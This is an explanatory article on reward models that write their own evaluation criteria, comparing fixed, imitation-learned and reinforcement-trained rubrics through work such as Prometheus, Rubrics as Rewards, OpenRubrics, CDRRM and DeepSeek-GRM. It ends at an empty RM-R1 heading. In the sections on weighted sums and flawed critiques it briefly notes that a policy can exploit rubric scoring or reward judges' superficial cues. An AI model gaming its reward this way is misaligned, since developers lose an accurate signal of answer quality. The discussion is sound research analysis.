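# Can reward models learn their own evaluation criteria? Reinforcement fine-tuning compared with supervised and fixed rubrics

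## What does it mean for a reward model to write its own criteria?

A reward model scores or ranks a language model's answers, usually so that developers can train the language model on those judgments. A simple program can check whether code runs or a sum is correct, but developers need a reward model for qualities that such a program can't check, such as whether a letter is kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a raw language model into a chat assistant, people compare a sample of answers and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Its predictions then replace human judgments for the rest of training. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes reward models as proxies for the real objective. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also mentions using them to filter training data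 and for using extra computation when a model is already in use, for instance by sampling several answers and keeping the best.

Many reward models return only a number. Others write an evaluation first, and some begin it with a list of criteria specific to the request. Such a model must decide what makes a good answer before it picks one. Researchers have taught models to do this by imitation and by reinforcement, but it is not obvious that either method teaches a model to choose its criteria well.

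### Scores and written verdicts

The human judgments mostly come as preference pairs, each with one prompt and two answers, the better one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Pairs are popular because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, it is far easier for both people and AI models to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

A scalar reward model outputs only a number. To build one, developers take a language model, add a small layer that produces a single score r for a prompt and an answer, and train it on preference pairs. The usual training rule, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

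P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))

Training adjusts the model so that this probability is high across the labelled pairs. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding five points to every score changes nothing. Training does not use the reasons why one answer was chosen over the other. If the chosen answers in the data happen to be longer, the model can improve its predictions by giving longer answers higher scores, and nobody will be able to tell this from the score alone.

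A generative reward model, or judge, keeps the language model's ability to write. It produces an evaluation in words and ends with a choice or a score, which a short program then extracts. Some judges compare two answers and name the better one; others give each answer its own mark. Because a language model produces text from left to right, whatever the judge writes before the verdict can influence the verdict. (Whether it does is a separate matter.)

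The extra writing takes time and computation, and the evidence on whether it helps is mixed. Lambert notes that generative reward models tend to score lower than scalar ones on reward-model tests. But Liu, Xu and colleagues surveyed direct comparisons in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) and found that generative models typically do better on some reasoning tasks when both kinds start from the same base model.

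### Criteria and rubrics

A criterion is one stated property on which a judge assesses an answer, and a rubric is a set of criteria, sometimes with weights. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "rubric" to educational measurement and distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, from atomic ones, which break quality down into yes-or-no items. The usual way to turn a rubric into a reward, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026), is to multiply the answer's score on each criterion by that criterion's weight and add up the results.

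A rubric is fixed if someone sets it before judging or training begins and doesn't change it afterward. A well-known example is the judge prompt for MT-Bench, a test for chat assistants, which lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider for every question. A fixed rubric can also be specific to one question, such as ten criteria a physician writes for a single medical question. A self-generated rubric is one that the judge, or a model that learns alongside it, writes for the prompt at hand.

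### One request judged three ways

Suppose a user writes: "My colleague Dana's father died on Sunday. I don't know her well. Please write a short note for the card." Reply A reads: "Dana, I was so sorry to hear about your father. I'm thinking of you and your family. Please don't worry about anything at work." Reply B reads: "Dear Dana, my condolences on the loss of your father. Grief is a normal response to loss. Rest, regular meals and talking to friends can all help you through it." Most people would probably send Reply A.

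A scalar reward model might give A a score of 1.8 and B a score of 1.1. By the formula above, the gap of 0.7 means a 67% chance that a person would prefer A. The model outputs only the scores, which don't show why A scored higher. The reason may be A's warmth, or that A is less formal than B.

A judge with a fixed rubric might score the two replies on accuracy, clarity and helpfulness, each out of five. Neither reply contains a falsehood and both are easy to read, so each gets full marks for accuracy and clarity. The judge gives A three points for helpfulness and B four, because B adds practical advice, so B wins 14 to 13.

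A judge that generates its own criteria might write these four: the note gives no unasked-for advice (weight 0.4), acknowledges the loss in plain words (0.3), suits two people who are not close (0.2), and fits on a card (0.1). Reply A meets all four and scores 1.0, while Reply B fails only the first and scores 0.6.

These numbers are invented. The same judge could have written "gives practical support" with half the weight and picked B. Criteria can fit a request closely and still be bad. The fixed rubric doesn't force the wrong answer either. A judge could read "helpfulness" as "helps the sender say the right thing to Dana" and prefer A for that reason. That judge would still be applying a standard specific to this request, but without writing it down. A self-generated rubric puts the standard in writing, where people can inspect it and training can change it.

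### Where the criteria come from, and how the judge learned

People often confuse where these judges' criteria come from with how the judges are built. The criteria can come from people, another model, or the judge itself. To build a judge, developers can prompt a general-purpose model with instructions, or train it further with supervised or reinforcement fine-tuning.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example outputs word by word. If an example evaluation of the condolence pair contains the criterion "offers no unasked-for advice", training raises the probability of those words in that order. When a stronger model, the teacher, writes the examples, this is called distillation. The student can learn a lot this way, including criteria it would never have written unprompted, but it is always trained to reproduce the teacher's text.

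In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model learns from its own attempts. For example, the judge writes eight complete evaluations of the condolence pair, and a program compares each verdict with the label. Each of the six evaluations that pick A receives a reward, and each of the two that pick B receives a penalty. Training then makes the rewarded evaluations more likely and the penalized ones less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method in this field, does this by comparing each attempt's reward with the average for its group. The model being trained is called the "policy", which can mean the judge here and the answering model elsewhere.

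The reward in this example is an outcome reward, because it depends only on whether the final verdict matches the label. The judge isn't trained to reproduce a teacher's wording, so it could in principle arrive at criteria that its examples lacked. But training reinforces the whole text of a successful evaluation. If one of the six successful evaluations included a pointless criterion about punctuation, that criterion also becomes more likely, at least until it causes wrong verdicts on other pairs. Reinforcement can also only strengthen what the model happens to write, which is one reason developers often put a supervised stage, called a "cold start", before it.

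Any source of criteria can be combined with any of these training methods. In one experiment in *Rubricon* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics automatically, an off-the-shelf model grades answers to health questions against criteria that physicians wrote. Other developers train a judge to apply rubrics it receives. Prometheus, which Shan and Shao cite, is an evaluator that learned from customized score rubrics. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses reinforcement to train a judge that applies rubrics but writes no criteria of its own. The judge earns reward by matching the median mark that several stronger models give on each criterion.

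In other work, a separate model writes the rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses a strong language model to write a rubric for each prompt, and its reinforcement learning trains the model that answers, not the judge. *CDRRM* (2026) distills a teacher model's rubrics into a smaller model that only writes rubrics, and also fine-tunes the judge that applies them. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains its rubric generator with GRPO, rewarding a rubric partly for ranking the report that people preferred above the one they rejected.

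A judge can also write its own criteria. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, first tried this with prompting alone. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without written principles and 75.9% with principles it had generated. Gemma-2-27B, a smaller model, improved from 59.1% to 64.0% on that set but did slightly worse on a test of instruction following. When the researchers kept only the principles that had led to correct scores, GPT-4o rose to 77.8% and Gemma to 68.0%. Some improvement was to be expected because the filter relied on the correct labels, but the result still suggests that good criteria help and that a prompt does not reliably produce them. The researchers then trained a judge, DeepSeek-GRM, to write better criteria. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, trained another such judge, which writes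 a weighted rubric for each chat request.

| Who supplies the criteria | Prompting only | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, or whoever hands the judge a rubric | Physicians' criteria in *Rubricon* | Prometheus, cited by Shan and Shao | Judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* |
| A separate model | Rubric writer in *Rubrics as Rewards* | Rubric generator and judge in *CDRRM* | Rubric generator in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* |
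| The judge itself | GPT-4o and Gemma in the test by Liu and colleagues | Early stage of DeepSeek-GRM and of RM-R1 | Final stage of DeepSeek-GRM and of RM-R1 |

The training method in the middle row refers to the model that writes the rubric, which may differ from the model that applies it. In the bottom row, RM-R1 writes its own rubrics after its supervised stage, but it learned to write them from evaluations by stronger models, so in a sense the criteria still come from a teacher. Finding out what reinforcement contributes therefore requires comparing the judge before and after the reinforcement stage, not just comparing a self-generated rubric with a fixed one.

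The phrase "supervised rubrics" is ambiguous for the same reason. It can mean rubrics that somebody gives the judge, as in the top row, or rubrics that a model has learned to write by imitation, as in the middle column. A supplied rubric stays the same when the judge changes, but a model that learned by imitation writes a new rubric for every prompt and may write a poor one when the prompt is unlike its training examples.

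In the DeepSeek-GRM paper, "RFT" stands for rejective fine-tuning, a supervised stage, though many readers will take it for reinforcement fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues sampled evaluations from an existing model, discarded those whose scores disagreed with the labels, dropped the prompts that the model always got right, and fine-tuned on what remained. They applied reinforcement learning afterwards. The results table of Chen and colleagues lists both "DeepSeek-GRM-27B-RFT", the model before reinforcement learning, and "DeepSeek-GRM-27B", the model after it.

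### Why a right verdict is weak evidence about the criteria

Researchers usually test a judge by its accuracy on labelled pairs. In *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a reward model earns a point whenever it scores the chosen answer above the rejected one, so guessing earns 50%. Malik and colleagues made a harder successor in which most questions have one right answer among four, so guessing earns 25% on those questions. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on *RewardBench*.

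A judge can often be right for a bad reason because it has so few verdicts to choose from. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared preference judgments with mathematics. Models that solved a math problem correctly had almost always reasoned validly, since there are so many possible wrong answers. On preference pairs, models frequently chose the right response but gave a flawed critique.

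*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a case similar to the condolence note. A user says that a presentation went terribly. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but its stated reason is that the sympathetic reply has a bulleted list. A policy trained against this judge could learn to write more lists.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, compared two sets of short advertisements and both chose the set that a human expert preferred. The expert gave four reasons, including that the losing set left out the product's name and ran over the length limit. An accuracy score gives both models full credit, although o3's reasons matched three of the expert's four and o3-mini's matched none. o3-mini had praised the emoji and the labels on each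 option.

Even sensible criteria don't prove that a judge used them, because it can reach its verdict on other grounds and then write criteria that happen to support it. Detecting this post-hoc rationalization requires changing the criteria and checking whether the verdict changes with them.

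## How do judges work when the rubric is fixed or learned by imitation?

The most rigid arrangement is a single rubric for every prompt. In Constitutional AI, a 2022 method, a model critiques and compares answers according to one list of written principles, and its feedback trains another model. Shan and Shao note that such methods assume that general principles transfer to every request.

An experiment in *Rubrics as Rewards* gave evidence against that assumption. The researchers trained some models using a generic list of criteria, such as whether the answer is concise and contains correct information, and others using rubrics specific to each question. The generic list gave worse results. The researchers attribute this to generic criteria missing what a particular question requires and the mistakes that models commonly make on it. For a question about a drug dose, for example, "contains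 correct information" leaves the judge to work out the correct dose.

### Rubrics that the user supplies

Another option is to train a judge to apply any rubric a user gives it. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) did this in *Prometheus*, when GPT-4 was the usual choice for grading against custom criteria. They disliked depending on GPT-4 because it was expensive, its workings were secret, and users couldn't control when its versions changed.

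Prometheus receives an instruction, an answer to grade, a reference answer that deserves full marks, and a rubric. The rubric names one criterion, such as whether an email is formal enough to send to one's boss, and describes what each score from 1 to 5 looks like. The judge writes feedback and then a score. To create training data, the researchers wrote 50 rubrics by hand and had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions for each rubric. For each instruction, it wrote five answers with feedback, one at each score. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat on the resulting 100,000 examples. On 45 custom rubrics, the larger version's scores correlated with human scores at 0.897, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4.

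Prometheus agreed with GPT-4's scores about as closely on 50 new rubrics (correlation 0.860) as on rubrics from its training (0.861). But the new rubrics came from a similar process, and the correlation was only about 0.47 on three tests from other sources. Variety in the training rubrics seems to have mattered. A comparison model trained on only 12 broad rubrics reached 0.454 on the new ones, hardly better than Llama-2-Chat with no extra training (0.450). However, it did better than Prometheus on a test that used those same 12 rubrics (0.517 to 0.467), so a specialized judge may be the better choice when the rubric never changes.

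The reference answer mattered more than the rubric. When Kim and colleagues trained the smaller version without rubrics, its correlation on new criteria fell from 0.847 to 0.745. Training it without reference answers lowered the correlation to 0.626. A judge with a reference answer doesn't have to solve the task itself. The Hugging Face model page *prometheus 7b v2.0* describes a successor that can also compare two answers.

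Prometheus still leaves it to the user to know what makes a good answer.

### A rubric for each prompt, frozen before training

*Rubrics as Rewards* uses a language model to write rubrics. It requires each rubric to draw on expert knowledge, cover many aspects of quality including common mistakes, mark some criteria as more important than others, and consist of items a judge can check one at a time without specialist knowledge.

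OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, using a reference answer to each question as a stand-in for an expert. The rubrics average 7.5 items, each labeled Essential, Important, Optional, or Pitfall (a common mistake). The rubrics stay fixed while a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, trains with GRPO. It writes 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini scores them against the rubric.

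In what the researchers call explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the usual weighted sum divided by the total weight:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Here c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it does not, and w is the criterion's weight. The division keeps every score between 0 and 1, so scores from long and short rubrics can be compared. An Essential item has a weight of 1.0, an Important one 0.7, and an Optional one 0.3. A Pitfall item has a weight of 0.9, which the answer earns by avoiding the mistake.

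One of the published rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose), but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. Suppose Answer A says the condition is severe and requires caution, works through the formula with all the patient's values, and recommends the full 780. Answer B recommends 150 and explains the danger of overcorrection, but shows no calculation.

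| Criterion, shortened | Label | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | Essential | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | Important | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | Important | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
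| Interprets the blood values as severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Doesn't overlook the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 5.3 | 2.7 | 2.6 |

Answer A scores 2.7 / 5.3 = 0.51 and Answer B scores 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49, so the dangerous answer gets the higher score. (The rubric and weights are real, but the answers and marks are invented.) The result depends on how strictly the judge applies the rubric. The full wording of the item about the calculation steps also mentions adjusting the dose for safety, so a strict judge would fail Answer A on that item, lowering its score to 0.38.

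*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the general problem with weighted sums, which is that an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. A policy can learn to exploit this.

In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, including the labels, and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10 without using the formula. It could then treat the overdose as disqualifying, whatever else Answer A gets right. But nobody can trace how the judge combined the criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* reports that implicit aggregation gave the best results overall, while fixed weights were easier to interpret but sometimes brittle. *Judging the Judges* (2026) has two judges score each answer using implicit aggregation and gives more weight to the more confident one.

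### How much the rubrics helped

The natural baseline is a judge that scores each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Training on rubrics with implicit aggregation improved results over training on those scores by up to a relative 31% on HealthBench, which grades answers to health questions against physicians' rubrics. HealthBench might favor a model trained on rubrics, but results also improved by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

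Another experiment in *Rubrics as Rewards*, with training questions from HealthBench itself, shows how much the reference answers contributed. Training on plain 1-to-10 scores led to a HealthBench score of 23.9%. Letting the judge compare each answer with a reference answer, still without a rubric, raised the score to 31.7%. Training with rubrics that o3-mini wrote from reference answers raised it to 35.9%, so the reference answers alone could provide about two thirds of that 12-point gain. Rubrics written without reference answers led to 32.0%, while physicians' rubrics did about as well as o3-mini's best, at 34.8%.

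Rubrics also made the choice of judge less important. When the researchers repeated the training with judges of different sizes, the resulting models scored 25.0% to 27.9% with rubrics and 22.0% to 25.4% without them. Rubrics improved scores most with the weakest judge, Qwen-7B-Instruct.

The weights seem to matter less than one might expect. When the researchers removed the importance labels, the HealthBench score went from 37.2% to 38.8%. When they kept only the Essential criteria, it fell to 34.9%. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) reports a similar result. It kept the criteria and the judge's marks the same and changed only how they were combined. Neither weights nor a hierarchy of criteria improved accuracy consistently, and the reported gain from weighting was just 0.27 percentage points.

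Weights also don't reliably control how much each criterion counts. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied judges that output a numerical confidence score for each criterion. Suppose a judge gives +10 on average to answers within a word limit and −10 to those over it, but only +2 to kind answers and −1 to unkind ones. The gaps are 20 and 3, so even with equal weights the word limit has almost seven times as much influence as kindness.

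Rescaling the scores so that every gap is the same size made the rankings worse in most of the researchers' tests, even though they used the correct labels to do it. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of answer groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. One reason is that rescaling magnifies the noise on criteria where the judge hardly distinguishes good answers from bad ones. Yes-or-no marks did far worse, at 31.4%, because they produce many ties. Fan and colleagues had more success with a cap on how far any one criterion can separate two answers.

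### Teaching a model to write rubrics

Having a strong commercial model write every rubric can be expensive. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues instead used such a model to write a training set, then fine-tuned smaller models on it. The resulting system, Rubric-RM, has a rubric generator and a judge.

The teacher, GPT-4.1-Mini, is given a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. In one example, the user asks for the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you." The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you" and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you." The teacher first turns the explicit request into a "hard rule" that the answer must put the sentence in its negative form. It then compares the two answers to derive "principles", such as that the answer should keep the meaning of the original while negating it. This principle would be much harder to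 spot from the prompt alone.

The teacher's instructions also require it to rephrase its observations as universal principles, and any criterion that refers to specific facts, names or topics is invalid. That rule would exclude "recommends about 150 mEq" from the rubric for the bicarbonate question. It would allow a broader criterion such as "gives accurate information", but the judge would then have to supply the correct dose itself. Although both methods produce a rubric for every prompt, the rubrics are therefore quite different in kind.

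A language model then compares the answers using only the new rubric, and the researchers discard the rubric if the verdict contradicts the label. When a prompt has more than two answers, the model compares them in pairs, and the threshold for keeping the rubric is correct verdicts on half the pairs. Four answers, for example, make six pairs. If the rubric leads to the right verdict on four of them, the researchers keep those four pairs as training examples, but if it succeeds on only two, they drop the rubric.

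The generator then learns to reproduce the rubrics that survive. Its training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

L = −Σ log p(R_t | x, R_<t)

In this formula, x is the prompt, R_t is the next token (a word or part of a word) in the teacher's rubric, and R_<t is the rubric text before it. The loss is low when the generator predicts the teacher's text well. For example, a token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the generator gave it a probability of 0.9, but about 2.3 if the probability was 0.1.

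The formula doesn't include the two answers. The teacher had both when it wrote the rubric, but the generator gets only the prompt and must predict which differences will matter, which is harder. However, the generator can't tailor the rubric to the answer it favors, and developers can store the rubric and use it for any number of answers.

The judge learns by imitation too, from evaluations that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite wrote. It picks the most objective criterion as a "gatekeeper", checks both answers against every item, and names a winner. In one test case, the user asks for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other judges chose a longer answer that broke the limit, and one of them praised its detail. Rubric-RM, which had listed the limit as a hard rule, chose correctly.

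Averaged over ten test scores, the 8-billion-parameter Rubric-RM reached 70.1, or 73.0 when it took the majority of five verdicts. The same base model, when the researchers merely prompted it to write rubrics and judge, scored 57.7. The two commercial models that had produced the training data scored 71.3 when they did both jobs themselves, so Rubric-RM came close to its teachers with a single verdict and passed them with five. It also beat the 7-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1, which scored at most 61.7. (Several of the same researchers went on to build Rubric-ARM, which trains both parts by reinforcement and so allows a closer comparison.)

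These figures warrant caution, partly because half of the ten scores come from tests of whether an answer follows explicit instructions, where hard rules are most useful. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, Rubric-RM scored 67.0, below the 74.8 of a 14-billion-parameter RM-R1. Liu and colleagues attribute the 12.4-point gain over the base model to better rubrics, but they had also fine-tuned the judge, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

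### A generator that sees the answers

*CDRRM* comes closer to isolating the effect of the rubric. Its teacher, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, examines each of two answers separately and must quote evidence for every strength or fault. It then writes a short rubric based on the differences it found. A similar filter removes rubrics that lead to the wrong verdict, and the generator learns from just 3,000 examples.

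An 8-billion-parameter judge with no training of its own averaged 85.8% on three tests of reward models with these rubrics and 76.4% without any rubric. The average was 79.0% when the generator had learned from rubrics that the teacher wrote in one step, without the separate diagnoses. Most of the improvement therefore came from how the teacher derived the criteria. Fine-tuning the judge on another 3,000 examples added only 1.2 points, and the best version, with 14 billion parameters, reached 88.3%.

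Unlike Rubric-RM's generator, this one reads both answers before it writes the rubric, which affects the criteria it chooses. In one example, the user wants an executive summary of a company's website, and the longer answer breaks off mid-sentence. The rubric's first rule is that the summary must not be cut off mid-sentence. The rule is sensible, but it would be unlikely to come first if the generator hadn't seen the faulty answer. In another example, a geometry problem, the rubric contains the correct solution. The generator has therefore done much of the judging by the time the rubric is written. If it misjudges which answer is better, it can just as easily write a rubric that favors the wrong one.

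### What imitation can and can't teach

The scores of Rubric-RM and CDRRM suggest that a model trained by imitation often writes useful rubrics, even for new prompts. Learning to do this also seems to take few examples. CDRRM averaged 85.6% when its generator was trained on 1,000 examples and only 86.0% with 12,000. Perhaps the base model already contained most of the necessary knowledge, and training only had to teach it what sort of criteria to write.

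But the loss doesn't measure whether the generator's criteria lead to correct verdicts. Suppose the teacher's rubric for the condolence note to Dana includes "The note offers no practical advice." At the word "no", the generator gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "some" a probability of 0.4, which adds about 0.5 to the loss. It would add the same amount if it split its probability this way between "note" and "message", even though writing "message" would be harmless and writing "some" would make the judge prefer the wrong reply. The loss also doesn't reward a good criterion that is missing from the teacher's rubric.

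The filters don't solve this problem, because they test the teacher's rubrics before training, not the ones the generator writes afterward. They also test each rubric as a whole, so a useless criterion survives if the others lead to the right verdict. Useless criteria may be common. *CDRRM* found that most examples in existing rubric data had at least seven criteria, and that deleting a few at random and retraining a reward model changed its accuracy by no more than 0.42 percentage points. A generator trained on such data learns to write the useless criteria too.

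### Why developers still use these methods

Rubrics that people can read before training starts are easier to audit. A physician could look at the bicarbonate rubric, notice that a response with an overdose can win, and raise the weight of the safety items. Nobody can correct a scalar reward model this way. A trained generator produces too many rubrics to read, but people can still check some of them. Liu and colleagues also run their generator without random sampling, so the same prompt should produce the same rubric each time.

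Frozen rubrics are also stable, so if scores rise during training, it can't be because someone made the criteria easier. But the same words can come to mean something different in practice, which Shan and Shao call semantic drift. For instance, "factual accuracy" is a different test for a model that is mostly right than for one that is mostly wrong. To measure drift, they suggest rescoring a fixed set of answers at intervals during training and computing 1 minus the correlation between the new and original scores. A value near zero would mean that the judge still ranks those answers as it did at the start. This measure has not been validated yet.

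Developers who write a rubric also choose what it rewards. According to Shan and Shao, the developers of GLM-5, a Chinese language model, defined criteria for role-playing data, including expressiveness, creativity and consistency over a long dialogue. Choosing the criteria can also bring a developer's cultural or political biases into the rubric, where others may mistake them for objective standards.

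## How does reinforcement train a judge that writes criteria and verdict together?

Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a rubric generator on whether its criteria lead to the right verdict, whereas the training loss in imitation learning doesn't depend on this. In the simplest arrangement, a single model writes the criteria, applies them and picks the better answer in one text, and training makes that whole text more or less likely depending on whether the pick is right. DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1, both from 2025, follow nearly the same recipe.

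### One training step

Suppose the judge writes eight evaluations in the earlier example of the condolence note to Dana. In five, it picks Reply A, which people preferred, and each of these gets a reward of +1. In the other three, it picks Reply B, and each gets −1.

GRPO turns each reward r into an advantage, which measures how much better that evaluation did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

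With five correct evaluations rewarded +1 and three wrong ones −1, the mean reward is (5 − 3) / 8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.97. Each correct evaluation therefore gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29. The wrong ones count for more because they are rarer. If only one of the eight were right, its advantage would be +2.65. If all eight were right, every advantage would be zero and the judge would learn nothing from the pair, so it makes sense to remove easy pairs before training. The DeepSeek-GRM researchers dropped pairs that a smaller model judged correctly in all three attempts.

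Every word in an evaluation gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a criterion, a quotation or the verdict. GRPO has no way to identify the criterion that led to the right choice. It can only sort criteria statistically, by how often each one turns up in correct and wrong evaluations. With invented counts, the result for Dana's note might look like this:

| Criterion | In correct evaluations (of 5) | In wrong evaluations (of 3) | Sum of advantages |
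|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no unasked-for advice | 4 | 0 | +3.10 |
| Uses correct punctuation | 2 | 1 | +0.26 |
| Is easy to read | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Gives practical support | 1 | 3 | −3.10 |

(The sums assume that all eight evaluations are equally long. In practice GRPO divides by length, so each word in a long evaluation gets a smaller push.)

Reinforcement makes the judge more likely to write the advice criterion and less likely to write the support criterion, as it should. It also makes the punctuation criterion slightly more likely by luck, but this effect should average out over thousands of pairs. The readability criterion appears in every evaluation, so its gains and losses cancel, and training doesn't push the judge to drop it even though it contributes nothing.

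Two safeguards keep the judge from changing too fast. GRPO compares each token's new probability with its probability when the judge wrote the evaluation, and ignores changes beyond a set ratio. RM-R1 sets the limit at 20%, so if a token in a correct evaluation had a probability of 0.50, raising it above 0.60 brings no further benefit in that update. GRPO also subtracts a penalty, β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the judge's probabilities have moved from those of the model before reinforcement. RM-R1 uses a β of 0.001 and DeepSeek-GRM uses 0.08. With smaller values, DeepSeek-GRM tended to collapse on some kinds of test question, including ordinary chat. The penalty probably also makes it harder for a judge to move away from the kind of criteria it wrote before reinforcement.

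### DeepSeek-GRM

Liu and colleagues train DeepSeek-GRM with a method they call Self-Principled Critique Tuning. The "principles" are the criteria, and the "critique" is the analysis that applies them. DeepSeek-GRM writes its principles at the start of each evaluation, after reading the request and the answers, so the reward for the verdict also trains the principles.

One user in the paper's examples asks for a review of behavioral neuroscience with explanations in analogies or metaphors. DeepSeek-GRM weights the depth of the analogies and coverage of the core material at 30% each, and clarity and engagement at 20% each. It then scores the two answers 8 and 9 out of 10, with the higher score going to the answer labeled as better. A scalar model built from the same base model scores the other answer higher. Because DeepSeek-GRM gives each answer its own score, it can also rate a single answer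 or rank more than two.

The idea came from a pilot experiment on Chat Hard, the difficult chat comparisons in *RewardBench*. Filtered principles helped GPT-4o and Gemma-2-27B more than the principles each model generated itself. GPT-4o generated all the filtered principles, so part of Gemma's improvement may come from using a stronger model's criteria.

Training begins with a supervised stage, called rejective fine-tuning, on filtered evaluations from DeepSeek-V2.5, a larger model. That model rarely judged some examples correctly, so Liu and colleagues also had it write evaluations with the right answer in the prompt. It then sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks, presumably because it no longer had to work out the answer. They saw this as a reason to use reinforcement, where the judge's prompt never includes the right answer. The supervised stage used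 186,000 evaluations along with about a million general instruction examples, and the reinforcement stage used 237,000 examples, with four evaluations of each.

Averaged over four tests of reward models, the judge scored 68.8 after the supervised stage and 69.9 after reinforcement. The researchers also trained a model on only the general instruction data, without the supervised evaluations. That model scored 66.1, and reinforcement raised it to 68.7, almost matching the first judge's score before reinforcement.

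The principles seem to have mattered more than either. A version of the final judge that wrote no principles scored 67.5, 2.4 points below the full version and lower than the judge that had no reinforcement training.

Most of the improvement from reinforcement on *RewardBench* was in reasoning (math and code), where accuracy rose from 79.2% to 83.8%. It rose from 77.2% to 78.3% on Chat Hard and fell from 94.7% to 94.1% on easier chat. The judge's evaluations also lengthened most on reasoning questions and barely at all on chat. In math and code, finding a mistake is usually harder than deciding that mistakes matter, so this pattern suggests that reinforcement may have improved the checking more than the choice of criteria. The math training data also helped with chat, since Chat Hard accuracy was only 70.4% without it.

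### Why voting helped more after reinforcement

The scores above come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. When Liu and colleagues sampled tokens with some randomness instead, reinforcement hardly changed the accuracy of a single evaluation, which went from 67.8 to 67.9. Reinforcement helped more when they added up the scores from eight evaluations, which raised the supervised judge by 1.5 points, to 69.3, and the reinforced judge by 2.7 points, to 70.6.

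This can happen because voting corrects only mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next. Voting wouldn't help a judge that is always right on 68 pairs out of 100 and always wrong on the other 32. But if a judge had a 68% chance of being right on every pair, the majority of nine independent attempts would be right about 87% of the time. Reinforcement seems to have moved DeepSeek-GRM a little toward the second kind of judge. According to the researchers, each set of principles offers a different perspective on the answers, so more sets give a more accurate picture.

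A programming example in the paper shows how the votes combine. Two answers are meant to compute a number sequence, but only Response 2 has the right formula. The first evaluation marks both formulas as wrong and gives each answer 8. The second gives the answers 5 and 9, and the third gives them 7 and 10, so Response 2 wins by 27 to 20. All three evaluations list the correctness of the calculation first, with a weight of 40%, so the first one's mistake was in checking the code rather than in choosing the criteria.

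After applying its four criteria, that evaluation also gives marks for instruction adherence, usefulness, level of detail and relevance, none of which is among those four, and then an overall score. It's unclear what the four criteria contributed to the overall score.

Liu and colleagues improved the voting with a meta reward model, a scalar model that predicts whether an evaluation is correct. They added up scores only from the half of the evaluations that this model rated highest. In the programming example, it gave the mistaken evaluation −15.8 and the others 1.3 and 1.7. With this filter, eight votes scored 72.0 and 32 votes scored 72.8, compared with 71.0 for 32 unfiltered votes. The filter improved the score more than reinforcement had under greedy decoding.

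The researchers also tested the principles with a different judge, GPT-4o. It scored 78.1% on Chat Hard with the principles DeepSeek-GRM had written, 77.8% with the filtered principles and 76.1% with none. This is good evidence that DeepSeek-GRM's principles were useful, because the judge was the same in all three conditions and nobody had used the labels to select those principles. But DeepSeek-GRM had read both answers before writing the principles, so they may have hinted at its verdict. The experiment also didn't include principles from the supervised stage, so the improvement may not be due to reinforcement.

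### RM-R1

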